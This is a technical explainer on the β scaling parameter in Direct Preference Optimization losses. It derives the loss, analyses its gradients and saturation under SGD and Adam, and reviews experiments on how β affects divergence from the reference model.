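# The scaling parameter in preference-optimisation losses and the tradeoff between reward and divergence from the reference model

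## Preference losses, the reference model and where the scaling parameter comes from

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. A person, or another model standing in for one, picks the better of two responses to a prompt. Training on many such judgements makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response that people pick. This stage usually follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers.

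The older method for this stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers first train a separate reward model to score responses the way the annotators would, then train the language model by trial and error to score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a single loss, computed directly on the pairs, can replace both steps. Their method, DPO, leaves the user one unusual number to choose, almost always written β. It is commonly described as controlling how far training may carry the model from its starting point. That description follows from a short derivation and depends on the derivation's assumptions.

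### Pairs, log-probabilities and the reference model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w and l stand for winner and loser). One dataset in the DPO experiments, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses and a label marking the preferred one.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product is extremely small for a response of hundreds of tokens, so researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The unit for natural logarithms is the nat, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability. If every token in a 200-token response has probability one half, the response has a log-probability of about −139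 nats.

The reference policy is a frozen model, usually the supervised fine-tuned one where preference training starts. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a model seen as a rule for choosing outputs.) Write π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference. The log-ratio of a response is log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x): how many nats training has added to or taken from that response. The margin Δ compares the two log-ratios in a pair:

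Δ = (log π(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)) − (log π(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x))

At the start of training the two models are identical, so Δ is zero. The margin measures only how much the relative likelihood of the two responses has changed from the reference model. If the reference already made the preferred response twenty times as likely as the rejected one, and the trained model still does, Δ remains zero even though the trained model ranks the pair correctly.

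To measure distance over all the responses a model might give, the field uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the trained model:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), with y sampled from π

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is asymmetric because it is an average over samples from π. A model that stopped giving answers that hold half of the reference's probability, and kept the rest in the same proportions, would have a divergence of only log 2, about 0.69 nats. The divergence is calculated over fresh samples from π, whereas Δ is calculated from two particular responses in a dataset, which another model may have written.

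Divergence figures from different papers can't be compared directly when their units differ. Rafailov and colleagues report the divergence per sequence, which is the sum of the divergences at each token position. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, reports it per token. For a 300-token answer, 0.05 nats per token is 15 nats per sequence, so a KL of 0.5 given without a unit could mean that the model has barely moved from the reference (if per sequence) or has moved very far (if per token).

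### A model of the annotator

To get from choices to a training objective one needs some account of how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a reward r(x, y), a single number for how good it is, and that the annotator perceives that number with some noise. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, spell the noise out. The annotator's impression of a response is its reward plus s times a random error, where the error follows a Gumbel distribution (a hump with a longer tail on the right) and s sets how large the errors are. The difference of two such errors follows a logistic distribution, and so the chance of choosing response 1 over response 2 is

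P(1 beats 2) = σ((r_1 − r_2) / s), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

σ is the sigmoid function. With s = 1, equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The preference model represents human values as one number plus logistic noise, which is not meant literally. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, treats the model as a local approximation and points out that the noise has to account for tired raters, vague instructions, differences in expertise, and honest disagreement about what a good answer is. The model's advantage is that its likelihood is simple.

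The choice probability depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes no choice probability, so the zero point is arbitrary. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, states the general condition for determining the scores in terms of a graph, where a line joins any two items that have been compared. If the graph is connected, one linear constraint, such as requiring the scores to sum to zero, is enough to determine them all. Preference datasets compare responses only within a prompt, so their graph has at least one separate piece per prompt. Each piece has its own arbitrary zero, which is convenient for DPO.

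### The penalised objective and its solution

RLHF does not simply maximise reward. It maximises expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference, where λ is a price in units of reward per nat. For a single prompt:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π

This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Both terms are averages over the same samples, so they merge into one:

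E[r(x, y) − λ · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Dividing by −λ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y) / λ]

Since r/λ is the logarithm of exp(r/λ), the reward can move into the denominator:

E[log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ)))]

This is nearly a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. The one obstacle is that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Call its sum Z(x) and divide by it, which gives a proper probability distribution:

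π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). Z(x) depends on the reference, the reward and λ, but not on π, so changing π affects only the divergence, and a divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. So the best policy is π_opt: the reference, with each response reweighted by exp(reward/λ). (Zhao gets the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.)

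To illustrate the reweighting, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the reference model assigns the highest probability to the response with reward 0.

| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL from reference, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Optimum, λ = 3 | 49% | 35% | 16% | 0.67 | 0.03 |
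| Optimum, λ = 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Optimum, λ = 0.5 | 7% | 27% | 66% | 1.59 | 1.06 |

Response C becomes common only when λ is low enough for its reward to outweigh its rarity under the reference. If the reference gave a response probability zero, it would stay at zero whatever its reward, because the reweighting multiplies the reference probability. Language models almost never assign exactly zero, but as Zhao notes, they assign some probabilities so small that the difference can be negligible in practice.

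Z is easy to compute for three responses but impossible for all possible texts, so RLHF uses reinforcement learning to approximate the optimum instead of calculating it exactly.

### From the solution to the loss

Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards. Instead of asking which policy is best for a given reward, one can ask for which reward a given policy is best. Taking logarithms of the solution and solving for r gives

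r(x, y) = λ · log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ · log Z(x)

The awkward Z(x) is still there, but it is the same for every response to the same prompt. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so it cancels:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = λ · Δ

This holds in the toy case. At λ = 1, the log-ratio is 1.23 nats for C and −0.77 nats for A. The margin between them is 2, which equals their difference in reward.

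Substituting λΔ for the reward gap in the annotator model gives a probability of σ(λΔ/s) for the choice that the annotator actually made. Write β for λ/s. Maximum likelihood, the usual recipe for fitting a model to observed choices, then says to minimise the average over all pairs of

−log σ(βΔ)

This is the DPO loss. It uses four log-probabilities for each pair, two from the model in training and two from the frozen reference, and requires no separate reward model and no sampling during training. β times the log-ratio of a response is its implicit reward, the score that the trained model in effect assigns to it. The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses, with the Plackett–Luce model in place of Bradley–Terry.

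Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards of the form β · log(π/π_ref) can represent any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can express, as long as the reference model gives every response a positive probability. Each set of rewards that differ only by a per-prompt constant then contains exactly one reward of this form, and so corresponds to a policy. However, the theorem concerns rewards defined over all possible responses, and a dataset covers only a tiny fraction of them. It does not determine how a finite training run treats the responses that nobody compared.

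### Why β has no meaning on its own

The DPO paper fixes s at 1, which makes λ and β equal, and uses the letter β for both. The comment beside `beta` in its published code describes it as the temperature that controls the strength of the KL penalty. A lot of later writing also uses β for both quantities.

Kruzhilov separates the weight on divergence from the reference model, λ, from the annotators' noise scale, s, and writes β as the ratio λ/s. Only this ratio appears in the loss. A β of 0.1 could mean λ = 0.1 with a noise scale of 1, or λ = 1 with a noise scale of 10, and the loss, its gradients and the trained model would be identical. Adding more preference pairs does not help distinguish these cases, because every pair enters the loss through the same product βΔ.

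The value of λ depends on the unit in which reward is measured. Doubling both the rewards and λ leaves exp(r/λ), and therefore the optimal policy, unchanged. Khorasani and colleagues observe that doubling both the rewards and the noise scale also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Reward has no natural unit, so a value such as λ = 0.1 is meaningful only relative to an assumed one. In the DPO paper, that unit is implicitly the scale of the annotators' noise.

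The same β gives a different tradeoff between reward and divergence when the labels are noisier. Suppose two teams collect labels on the same pairs, and the true difference in quality within each pair is 2 units. One team's annotators are careful (s = 1) and choose the better response 88% of the time. The other team's annotators are noisier (s = 2) and choose it 73% of the time. Both teams train with β = 0.1. If the model fits these proportions exactly, βΔ equals the log-odds of the choice, which are 2 for the careful team and 1 for the noisy one, so the margins Δ are 20 nats and 10 nats. The same quality gap therefore produces half the movement for the noisy team, whose penalty per nat is twice as large in units of true reward.

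The scale can be fixed by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on merging models for personalisation, has the same ambiguity between the weights on several reward components and the temperature of the user's choices, and removes it by requiring the weights to sum to one. Setting s = 1 in DPO is a similar convention, and is just as harmless as long as everyone remembers that it is a convention.

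Extra information could also determine the noise scale. Annotators can often say how strongly they prefer a response, and Khorasani and colleagues ask when such strengths, treated as known thresholds in fixed units of reward, would be enough. Their theorem requires thresholds that cannot be written as differences between scores, with one score per response. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C for the same prompt, thresholds of 1, 1 and 2 do not help, because scores of 2, 1 and 0 reproduce them. Thresholds of 1, 1 and 1 do fix the scale, because no such scores reproduce them. A single comparison never fixes the scale, and most prompts in their training data have only one distinct pair. The theorem also assumes that the model's underlying comparison scores are known, although nobody observes them. It is therefore more useful for explaining what ordinary preference data lacks than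 as a method for estimating the scale.

The same paper questions whether one s is enough. Agreement among annotators surely varies from prompt to prompt, but a single β treats a vague request for advice and an arithmetic problem with one right answer as equally noisy. The paper also uses a variant of the loss that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, so the coefficient multiplies nats per token. For two responses of 200 tokens each, a per-token coefficient of 10 is equivalent to a per-sequence β of 0.05. Papers use the same letter for both coefficients, although their values are not comparable.

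### The textbook reading

If the annotators and the unit of reward are fixed, β and λ rise and fall together. The solution above then implies that a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference, which is the rule most practitioners learn first.

For the exact optimum this is a theorem. As 1/λ grows, the divergence of π_opt from the reference grows at a rate equal to 1/λ times the variance of the reward under π_opt. A variance is never negative, so the divergence can never shrink as λ falls. At the extremes, as Zhao describes them, a very large λ leaves the reference almost untouched, and a λ near zero puts all the probability on the highest-reward responses that the reference can produce. On a single pair the rule is simpler still. If annotators choose the preferred response 88% of the time, the fitted margin is 2/β: 20 nats at β = 0.1 and 4 nats at β = 0.5. (Twenty nats multiplies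 the odds by nearly five hundred million, which sounds alarming, but spread over a 200-token response it is a tenth of a nat per token.)

The rule is guaranteed only at the exact optimum. Kruzhilov reports training runs at a fixed learning rate in which the smallest values of β barely changed the model, the opposite of what the rule predicts.

Rafailov and colleagues give one reason for penalising divergence from the reference model. A learned reward is accurate near the responses it was trained on, but its scores become unreliable when the policy moves far from them. Zhao gives length as an example. Annotators may prefer detailed answers because the short ones left out an important caveat, and a model optimised hard on those choices can end up padding every answer.

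Another reason to stay near the reference model is diversity. With λ near zero, the optimum gives the same top-scoring answer every time, which is a poor result when people ask for stories or suggestions. Staying near the reference is also a simple way to keep abilities that the preference pairs don't cover. The reference writes fluently and follows instructions, and it learned to do so from far more data than any preference set contains.

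### What the practitioner has to decide

The derivation assumes that a reference model has already been chosen. The usual choice is the supervised fine-tuned model that also produced the responses in the pairs. Often no such model exists because the pairs came from elsewhere. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the preferred responses and used it as the reference. Both Δ and the KL divergence are measured relative to the reference model, so changing it changes the effect of a given β.

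In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) classify many DPO variants by how they handle data, learning framework, constraints and properties of the model such as length bias. Many variants keep the form −log σ(β · z) and change z, the term that β multiplies. Others use β differently. IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), for example, uses a squared error with a target margin of 1/(2β), so a β value carried over from DPO has a different meaning there.

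After choosing the reference model and the loss, practitioners still need a starting value for β. It can't be read off the derivation, which leaves the unit of reward open, so it is hard to avoid trying several values and deciding what to compare across the runs. Practitioners also have to decide when to stop training. The formula for π_opt describes the fully optimised policy, but in practice training stops before reaching it, and the model people use is the checkpoint from that point.

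## How the parameter shapes the loss and the speed of training

Training usually stops short of the optimum, so the result also depends on the path the optimiser takes. β affects that path through the gradient of the loss in two ways. It multiplies the size of every update, and it sets the margin at which a pair stops contributing. A larger β therefore makes the early updates bigger but stops them at a smaller margin. Some descriptions of β contradict each other because each covers only one of these effects.

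### Slope and curvature

For a single pair, the DPO loss is

L(Δ) = −log σ(βΔ) = log(1 + e^(−βΔ))

Its slope is the change in loss per nat of margin. Its curvature is the rate at which the slope changes.

slope = −βσ(−βΔ)

curvature = β²σ(βΔ)σ(−βΔ)

The factor σ(−βΔ) is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the choice the annotator did not make. It starts at one half and shrinks as the margin Δ grows. The slope of the loss is, in magnitude, β times this probability. The curvature, β²σ(βΔ)σ(−βΔ), peaks at β²/4 when Δ = 0, where both sigmoid factors equal one half. Multiplying β by ten therefore makes the initial slope ten times steeper and the initial curvature a hundred times larger.

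| β | Δ, nats | βΔ | Loss | Slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 0.0067 | −0.0033 | 0.0017 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | −7 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.313 | −0.027 | 0.0020 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 0.0067 | −0.00067 | 0.000066 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.005 | 0.000025 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.644 | −0.0048 | 0.000025 |
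| 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.474 | −0.0038 | 0.000024 |

At zero margin, the slope of the loss is fifty times steeper for β = 0.5 than for β = 0.01. At a margin of 50 nats, the slope is steeper for β = 0.01, where it is still three quarters of its initial value, than for β = 0.5, where it is almost zero.

A pair is saturated when its margin is so large that the loss gives it almost no gradient. The boundary is not sharp, but βΔ = 5 is a reasonable mark. At that point the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 99.3%, and the slope is about 1.3% of its initial value. A pair reaches this mark when Δ is 10 nats for β = 0.5, 50 nats for β = 0.1 and 500 nats for β = 0.01.

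Five hundred nats is a very large margin. A 200-token response with a log-probability of −139 nats under the reference can gain at most 139 nats, so at least 361 of the 500 would have to come from making the rejected response less likely.

When training moves a pair the wrong way, Δ becomes negative and the slope levels off at −β. The weight on a pair therefore never exceeds twice its initial value, however badly the model ranks the two responses.

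### One number, two effects

The margin depends on the model's weights, so by the chain rule the gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β · σ(−βΔ) · (gradient of Δ with respect to the weights)

In *SP²DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the factor β the scale and the factor σ(−βΔ) the saturation. They prove that changing a pair's β is not equivalent to giving the pair a different weight in the loss. A fixed weight multiplies the slope by the same amount at every margin, but in the table, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplies it by 10 at zero margin, by 5.7 at 10 nats and by 0.18 at 50 nats.

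Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimiser, computes the gradient on a small batch of pairs, multiplies it by a learning rate η and subtracts the result from the weights. Halving β at the start of training has the same effect as halving η. Kruzhilov works out the consequence for the margin. Let g be the length of the gradient of Δ. One step moves the weights a distance of ηβσ(−βΔ)g in the direction in which Δ rises fastest, and Δ rises by g times that distance:

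change in Δ per step ≈ ηg²βσ(−βΔ)

If g stayed constant, N such steps would add up to

βΔ + e^(βΔ) − 1 = ηg²β²N

Because β is squared on the right-hand side of the equation, a pair needs a hundred times as many steps to reach a given value of βΔ at β = 0.01 as at β = 0.1. The margin must be ten times as large, and each step increases it by a tenth as much. In real training, g changes and the pairs in a batch also affect one another's margins, so the equation describes how training time scales with β but can't predict the exact number of steps.

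Many losses related to DPO also have a gradient multiplied by β. Kruzhilov derives this for any loss of the form −log F(βΔ), where each choice of F describes a different kind of annotator noise. The factor also appears in KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, and in SimPO, which uses no reference model. IPO is an exception because its slope at zero margin is −1/β, so lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the first updates ten times larger.

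### Why very small values can fail to train

On the textbook reading, a tiny β should let the model move very far from the reference. Kruzhilov explains why it may hardly move at all. His model supposes that training on a pair has in effect stopped once the size of the slope falls below some tolerance t. This tolerance stands for several things at once: the noise from random batches, the decay of the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the limited number of steps. The stopping condition is

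βσ(−βΔ) = t

Since σ(−βΔ) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ)), solving for the margin gives

Δ_stop = (1/β) · log(β/t − 1)

At the start of training, the slope of the loss has size β/2. If β is below 2t, this slope is already below the tolerance t, and the model never starts learning from the pair. Kruzhilov calls this range of β the dead zone.

The stopping margin climbs quickly as β rises just above 2t. Setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives log v = 1 + 1/v, where v = β/t − 1. The solution is v ≈ 3.59, so the margin peaks at β ≈ 4.6t, where it is about 0.28/t nats. Beyond the peak, the margin declines roughly as log(β/t)/β, so a larger β does keep the model closer to the reference.

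The tolerance t depends on the learning rate η, so it is not a property of the loss alone. At a fixed noise level, t is inversely proportional to ηg², so halving the learning rate doubles t and moves both the dead zone and the peak to twice the β. Whether β = 0.01 is small therefore depends on the learning rate.

Kruzhilov tested the prediction on HelpSteer3, a set of human preference judgements with 36,299 pairs for training and 1,920 for validation. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a chat model with four billion parameters, using SGD at a learning rate of 0.0002. The training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

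The initial gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% between β = 0.0005 and β = 0.01, as the formula requires. The final divergence did not follow the textbook rule. Averaged over five random seeds, it rose from 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at β = 0.0005 the model had barely moved. A denser sweep covered more values of β, with one to five seeds at each. The last column here shows Δ_stop for t = 0.000637, the tolerance obtained by fitting the formula to the measured margins.

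| β | KL, nats per token | Mean margin, nats | Δ_stop, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 380 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 429 |
| 0.003 | 0.99 | 152 | 437 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 269 |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 45 | 171 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 21 |

The measurements show the same rise, peak and decline as the model, but the rest of the agreement is looser than it may appear. Kruzhilov fitted t to this same sweep, so the location of the peak is not a successful prediction. Near the peak, the measured averages are about a third of the stopping margins, which he attributes partly to the difference between one idealised pair and the very uneven margins of a whole dataset. The model also places β = 0.001 inside the dead zone, but the divergence there reached 0.35 nats per token, more than at β = 0.02.

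A peak can also occur without a tolerance. If the number of steps in the SGD equation above is fixed, the margin grows in proportion to β when β is very small and falls off roughly as log(β)/β when β is large. The maximum is exactly where βΔ = 2, at β = √((1 + e²)/(ηg²N)). Kruzhilov's measurements for this sweep, a g of about 250 and learning rates that add up to 0.91 over the run, would put the peak near 0.012, which is about four times too high. His estimate of g grew to about 365 during training, which lowers the figure to 0.008. These simple arguments explain why some intermediate β moves the model farthest, but a practitioner can't use either of them to find that β in advance.

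From β = 0.003 upwards, a range that includes the values in common use, every increase in β reduced the divergence, which is the textbook effect. All of these results come from one author, who ran his experiments on three datasets using LoRA on models with between 2.7 and 4 billion parameters. He leaves open whether the same numbers would hold for larger models or for training that updates every weight.

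### Equal losses, different models

The loss depends only on the product βΔ, so a pair with a margin of 100 nats at β = 0.01 has the same loss, 0.313, as a pair with a margin of 50 nats at β = 0.02. A lower loss does not always mean more movement. In the first table, the pair at 50 nats with β = 0.01 has a higher loss than the pair at 10 nats with β = 0.1, despite its larger margin.

Training runs with the same product of β and learning rate η can have nearly the same validation loss but diverge from the reference model by different amounts. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, a preference set with labels from AI feedback, using either β = 0.01 and η = 0.001 or β = 0.02 and η = 0.0005. With four seeds each, the validation losses differed by at most 0.005 from the end of the first epoch (one pass through the data). After six epochs, the losses were 0.5210 and 0.5219, while the divergences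 were 0.81 and 0.28 nats per token.

On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo, the run at β = 0.01, which had moved farther from the reference model, had a win rate of 48.6%, compared with 62.4% for the run at β = 0.02, after correcting for the judge's preference for long answers. It also scored about two points lower on IFEval, which checks by program whether a response obeys explicit instructions. The learning rates differed too, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to β. The results do show that the lowest validation loss is no guide for choosing β.

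The step formula explains the near-identical losses. A run stalls when the change in Δ per step, ηg²βσ(−βΔ), becomes too small to distinguish from the noise. If two runs have the same ηβ and similar g, they stall at the same value of βΔ. The run with the larger β reaches that value first and slows down. The other reaches it later, with a margin Δ about twice as large.

The match does not always hold. In single-seed comparisons, the divergence of the matched runs differed about tenfold on HelpSteer3 and six- to eightfold for Ministral-3B on UltraFeedback. On the noisier Helpful and Harmless dialogues, the validation losses also differed, by up to 0.03, and the divergences differed by a factor of two to three.

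### What Adam and RMSprop hide

People usually fine-tune language models with Adam or its variant AdamW rather than plain SGD. These optimisers remove most of β's effect on the size of the updates.

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. The step is

η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, 10⁻⁸ by default in the PyTorch library. Now write each gradient as β times a remainder h. The average m is then proportional to β, and so is √v. Dividing numerator and denominator by β gives

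η · m_h / (√v_h + ε/β)

with m_h and v_h computed from h alone. As long as ε/β is much smaller than √v_h, β has dropped out. RMSprop, a simpler relative of Adam, divides the current gradient by the same root mean square, so the same algebra applies to it.

Only a factor common to all gradients cancels. The β inside the sigmoid remains and still determines where each pair saturates. If β varies between pairs, their relative weights within a batch don't cancel either.

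Training also stalls for different reasons under Adam. As pairs saturate and their gradients shrink, √v then shrinks too, so smaller gradients alone do not make the steps small. Adam slows mainly because the remaining gradients vary in direction from batch to batch and because the learning rate decays. The tolerance t, which Kruzhilov defines as a minimum slope, has no direct equivalent under Adam.

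The cancellation fails when β is so small that ε/β is comparable to √v_h. Kruzhilov estimates where that happens from his training logs. At the start of training, the steps would halve at β ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, and at 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for Mamba-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. They would shrink by 10% at values nine times as high. These thresholds fall steeply once training has started and the gradients grow.

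His AdamW runs agree with these estimates. On UltraFeedback, runs with β at 10⁻⁶ or below stayed near the reference with a loss close to log 2, while a run at β = 0.001 learned clearly. With Adam's default settings, then, training with β at 0.01 or above should avoid the dead zone. A larger ε, which some people use for numerical stability, can extend the dead zone into this range. Raising ε to 10⁻⁶ would multiply the thresholds by a hundred, putting the 10% reduction for the Mamba-2 run near β = 0.01, inside the usual range.

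With gradient clipping switched on, an SGD sweep over β also varies how much the gradients are clipped. Clipping scales the whole gradient down to a threshold length when it exceeds that length, and under SGD it affects large values of β first. In the HelpSteer3 sweep the initial gradient had a length of about 125β, so a threshold of 1 would take effect for β above 0.008. The first updates at β = 0.01 and β = 0.1 would then have the same length, whereas without clipping the update at β = 0.1 would be ten times as large. The difference returns later, when the gradients fall below the threshold at different times.

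Kruzhilov notes that, under Adam, clipping shrinks the gradients and so raises the β below which cancellation fails. This hardly matters at ordinary clipping thresholds, because a gradient of length 1 spread over the 33 million weights in his LoRA runs still has a typical size of 0.00017 per weight, about 17,000 times Adam's default ε.

### Dividing the loss by β

If the multiplication by β is unwanted, one can divide it out. The loss becomes

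(1/β) · log(1 + e^(−βΔ))

and its slope is −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −1/2 for every β. The value at zero margin is now log(2)/β, about 69 at β = 0.01 and 7 at β = 0.1, which makes the curves awkward to plot together. Subtracting this constant gives the loss that Kruzhilov proposes:

(1/β) · log((1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2)

The shifted and rescaled loss is zero at Δ = 0 for every β. Its curvature is at most β/4, so β now affects how soon the curve bends but not its initial slope. As β approaches zero, the loss becomes the straight line −Δ/2, which never saturates and has no lower bound. For very large β, it approaches a hinge that is zero for positive margins and −Δ for negative ones.

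The stopping condition becomes σ(−βΔ) = t, with the solution

Δ_stop = (1/β) · log((1 − t)/t)

For any t below one half, the stopping margin is proportional to 1/β, as in the textbook rule, with no dead zone or peak.

The same models minimise the normalised loss and the original, because dividing a function by a positive number and subtracting a constant do not change where its minimum is. Under SGD, training also follows the same path if the learning rate is β times the original one. Kruzhilov checked this on HelpSteer3 with eight seeds per loss. The length-corrected win rates were 54.7% for standard DPO and 55.5% for the normalised version, with no statistically significant difference on any measure. He does not claim an improvement over a standard run with a well-chosen learning rate.

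The gain is convenience, as someone using SGD can change β without retuning the learning rate for the lost factor. The gain is much smaller under Adam at ordinary values of β, because Adam already removes constant factors from the gradient.

Kruzhilov also recommends the normalised loss because its values are comparable across β. This holds only while pairs are far from saturation, where the loss is close to −Δ/2 for any β. A pair with Δ = 50 nats contributes −21.9 at β = 0.01 but −6.9 at β = 0.1, where it is close to the floor of −log(2)/β. In a three-epoch version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the final training losses were −17.5 at β = 0.01 and −9.0 at β = 0.02, a difference that is hidden in the standard loss. In the six-epoch runs, the smaller β again gave the lower normalised loss, but that model had the lower win rate.

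### Two opposite descriptions of a larger β

In the textbook reading, larger values of β anchor the model more tightly to the reference. He and colleagues write the reverse, that larger values enforce stronger updates and smaller values anchor the model more tightly. On the *DPO* page of AWS's manual for its SageMaker training service, the parameter similarly "Controls how strongly the model enforces preference rankings".

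The textbook reading is correct at the optimum, because the fitted margin for given labels is inversely proportional to β. This assumes the labels are noisy enough for a finite optimum to exist. The account of anchoring by He and colleagues is wrong for a fully trained model with a single β.

In the first steps of SGD, a larger β does produce stronger updates. The margin grows by about ηg²β/2 per step, so after the same small number of steps, the run with the larger β is farther from the reference model.

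The run with the smaller β then overtakes the other. For β = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the slopes are equal at a margin of about 31 nats, and beyond that the smaller β has the larger gradient. According to the SGD equation with constant g, the β = 0.01 run catches up later, at a margin of about 46 nats, and stays ahead from then on. Similarly, in the HelpSteer3 sweep, the divergence at β = 0.002 overtook the divergence at β = 0.01 after the third epoch. Comparing those runs after two epochs and after six could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the effect of β.

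With Adam, the early advantage of a larger β mostly disappears because the first updates are about the same size for any ordinary value. Raising a single, global β therefore does little to speed up learning from the preferences, and the learning rate is the setting to use for that.

He and colleagues' wording makes more sense for their method, which gives each pair its own β between 0.03 and 0.3 based on the size and certainty of the difference in quality. Within a batch, a pair at 0.3 starts with ten times the weight of a pair at 0.03, and Adam does not remove that ratio. This advantage is also temporary, because the pair at 0.3 has the smaller slope beyond about 10 nats. It reaches βΔ = 5 at 17 nats, while the other reaches it at 167. The important pairs therefore get more weight early in training, but their loss flattens at a smaller margin.

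The AWS page omits all of these conditions, and its name for the parameter is confusing. It calls the β of the DPO loss `adam_beta`, with a permitted range of 0.001 to 0.1. In most software, names like this refer to the decay rates of Adam's running averages, which are typically 0.9 or higher. If a user raises the setting from 0.01 to 0.1 to enforce the rankings more strongly, the loss saturates at 50 nats instead of 500, and after a long enough run the model may well have changed less than it would have at 0.01.

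## Why the parameter does not by itself fix the distance from the reference

The DPO loss contains no KL penalty, and training never measures the KL divergence, which would require fresh samples from the model. The penalty in the RLHF objective therefore carries over to DPO only at the exact optimum, and only if the dataset has two properties that ordinary preference datasets lack: it covers the responses the model might give, and it shows how often annotators disagree.

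### One label per pair

The optimal margin on a pair is the log-odds of the annotators' choice divided by β. If they choose the preferred response 75% of the time, the log-odds are 1.10, and the optimal margin is 2.2 nats at β = 0.5, 11 nats at β = 0.1 and 110 nats at β = 0.01. But a typical dataset has only one label for each pair, so the observed frequency is 100%, the log-odds are infinite, and the optimal margin is infinite at every β.

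This argument comes from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. It can apply even when annotators sometimes disagree. If annotators chose the better response 80% of the time and each pair had three independent labels, all three labels would match for about half of the pairs.

The paper includes a small demonstration with three possible responses, A, B and C, and one label for each pair: A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. After 18,000 steps of Adam, DPO had moved practically all the probability to A at every regularisation strength tested.

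In a real run, the margin is finite because training stops. Under the idealised SGD equation with constant g, the margin of a nearly saturated pair grows logarithmically with the number of steps. Each doubling of the steps adds about log(2)/β, which is 7 nats at β = 0.1 and 69 nats at β = 0.01. A smaller β can therefore still produce a larger margin when the optimum is infinite, but its size depends on the length of the run.

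Limited capacity also helps keep the margins finite. A network can't set the margin of each pair separately, because an update on one pair also changes the margins of similar pairs. Conflicting labels on similar pairs therefore have much the same effect as annotators disagreeing about one pair.

Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 sweep suggests that the labels alone did not determine the margins. At an exact optimum with fixed log-odds, the product of β and the mean margin would be the same in every run, but in the sweep it rose from 0.75 at β = 0.01 to 3.6 at β = 0.3.

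Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF's separate reward model protects it from this problem, even though RLHF starts from the same labels. Fitting perfectly consistent labels would require infinite rewards, but engineers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise describes the learned reward as an important source of regularisation that DPO lacks.

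With finite rewards, the KL penalty does impose a limit. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that if every learned reward lies between −R and R, the RLHF optimum satisfies

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/λ

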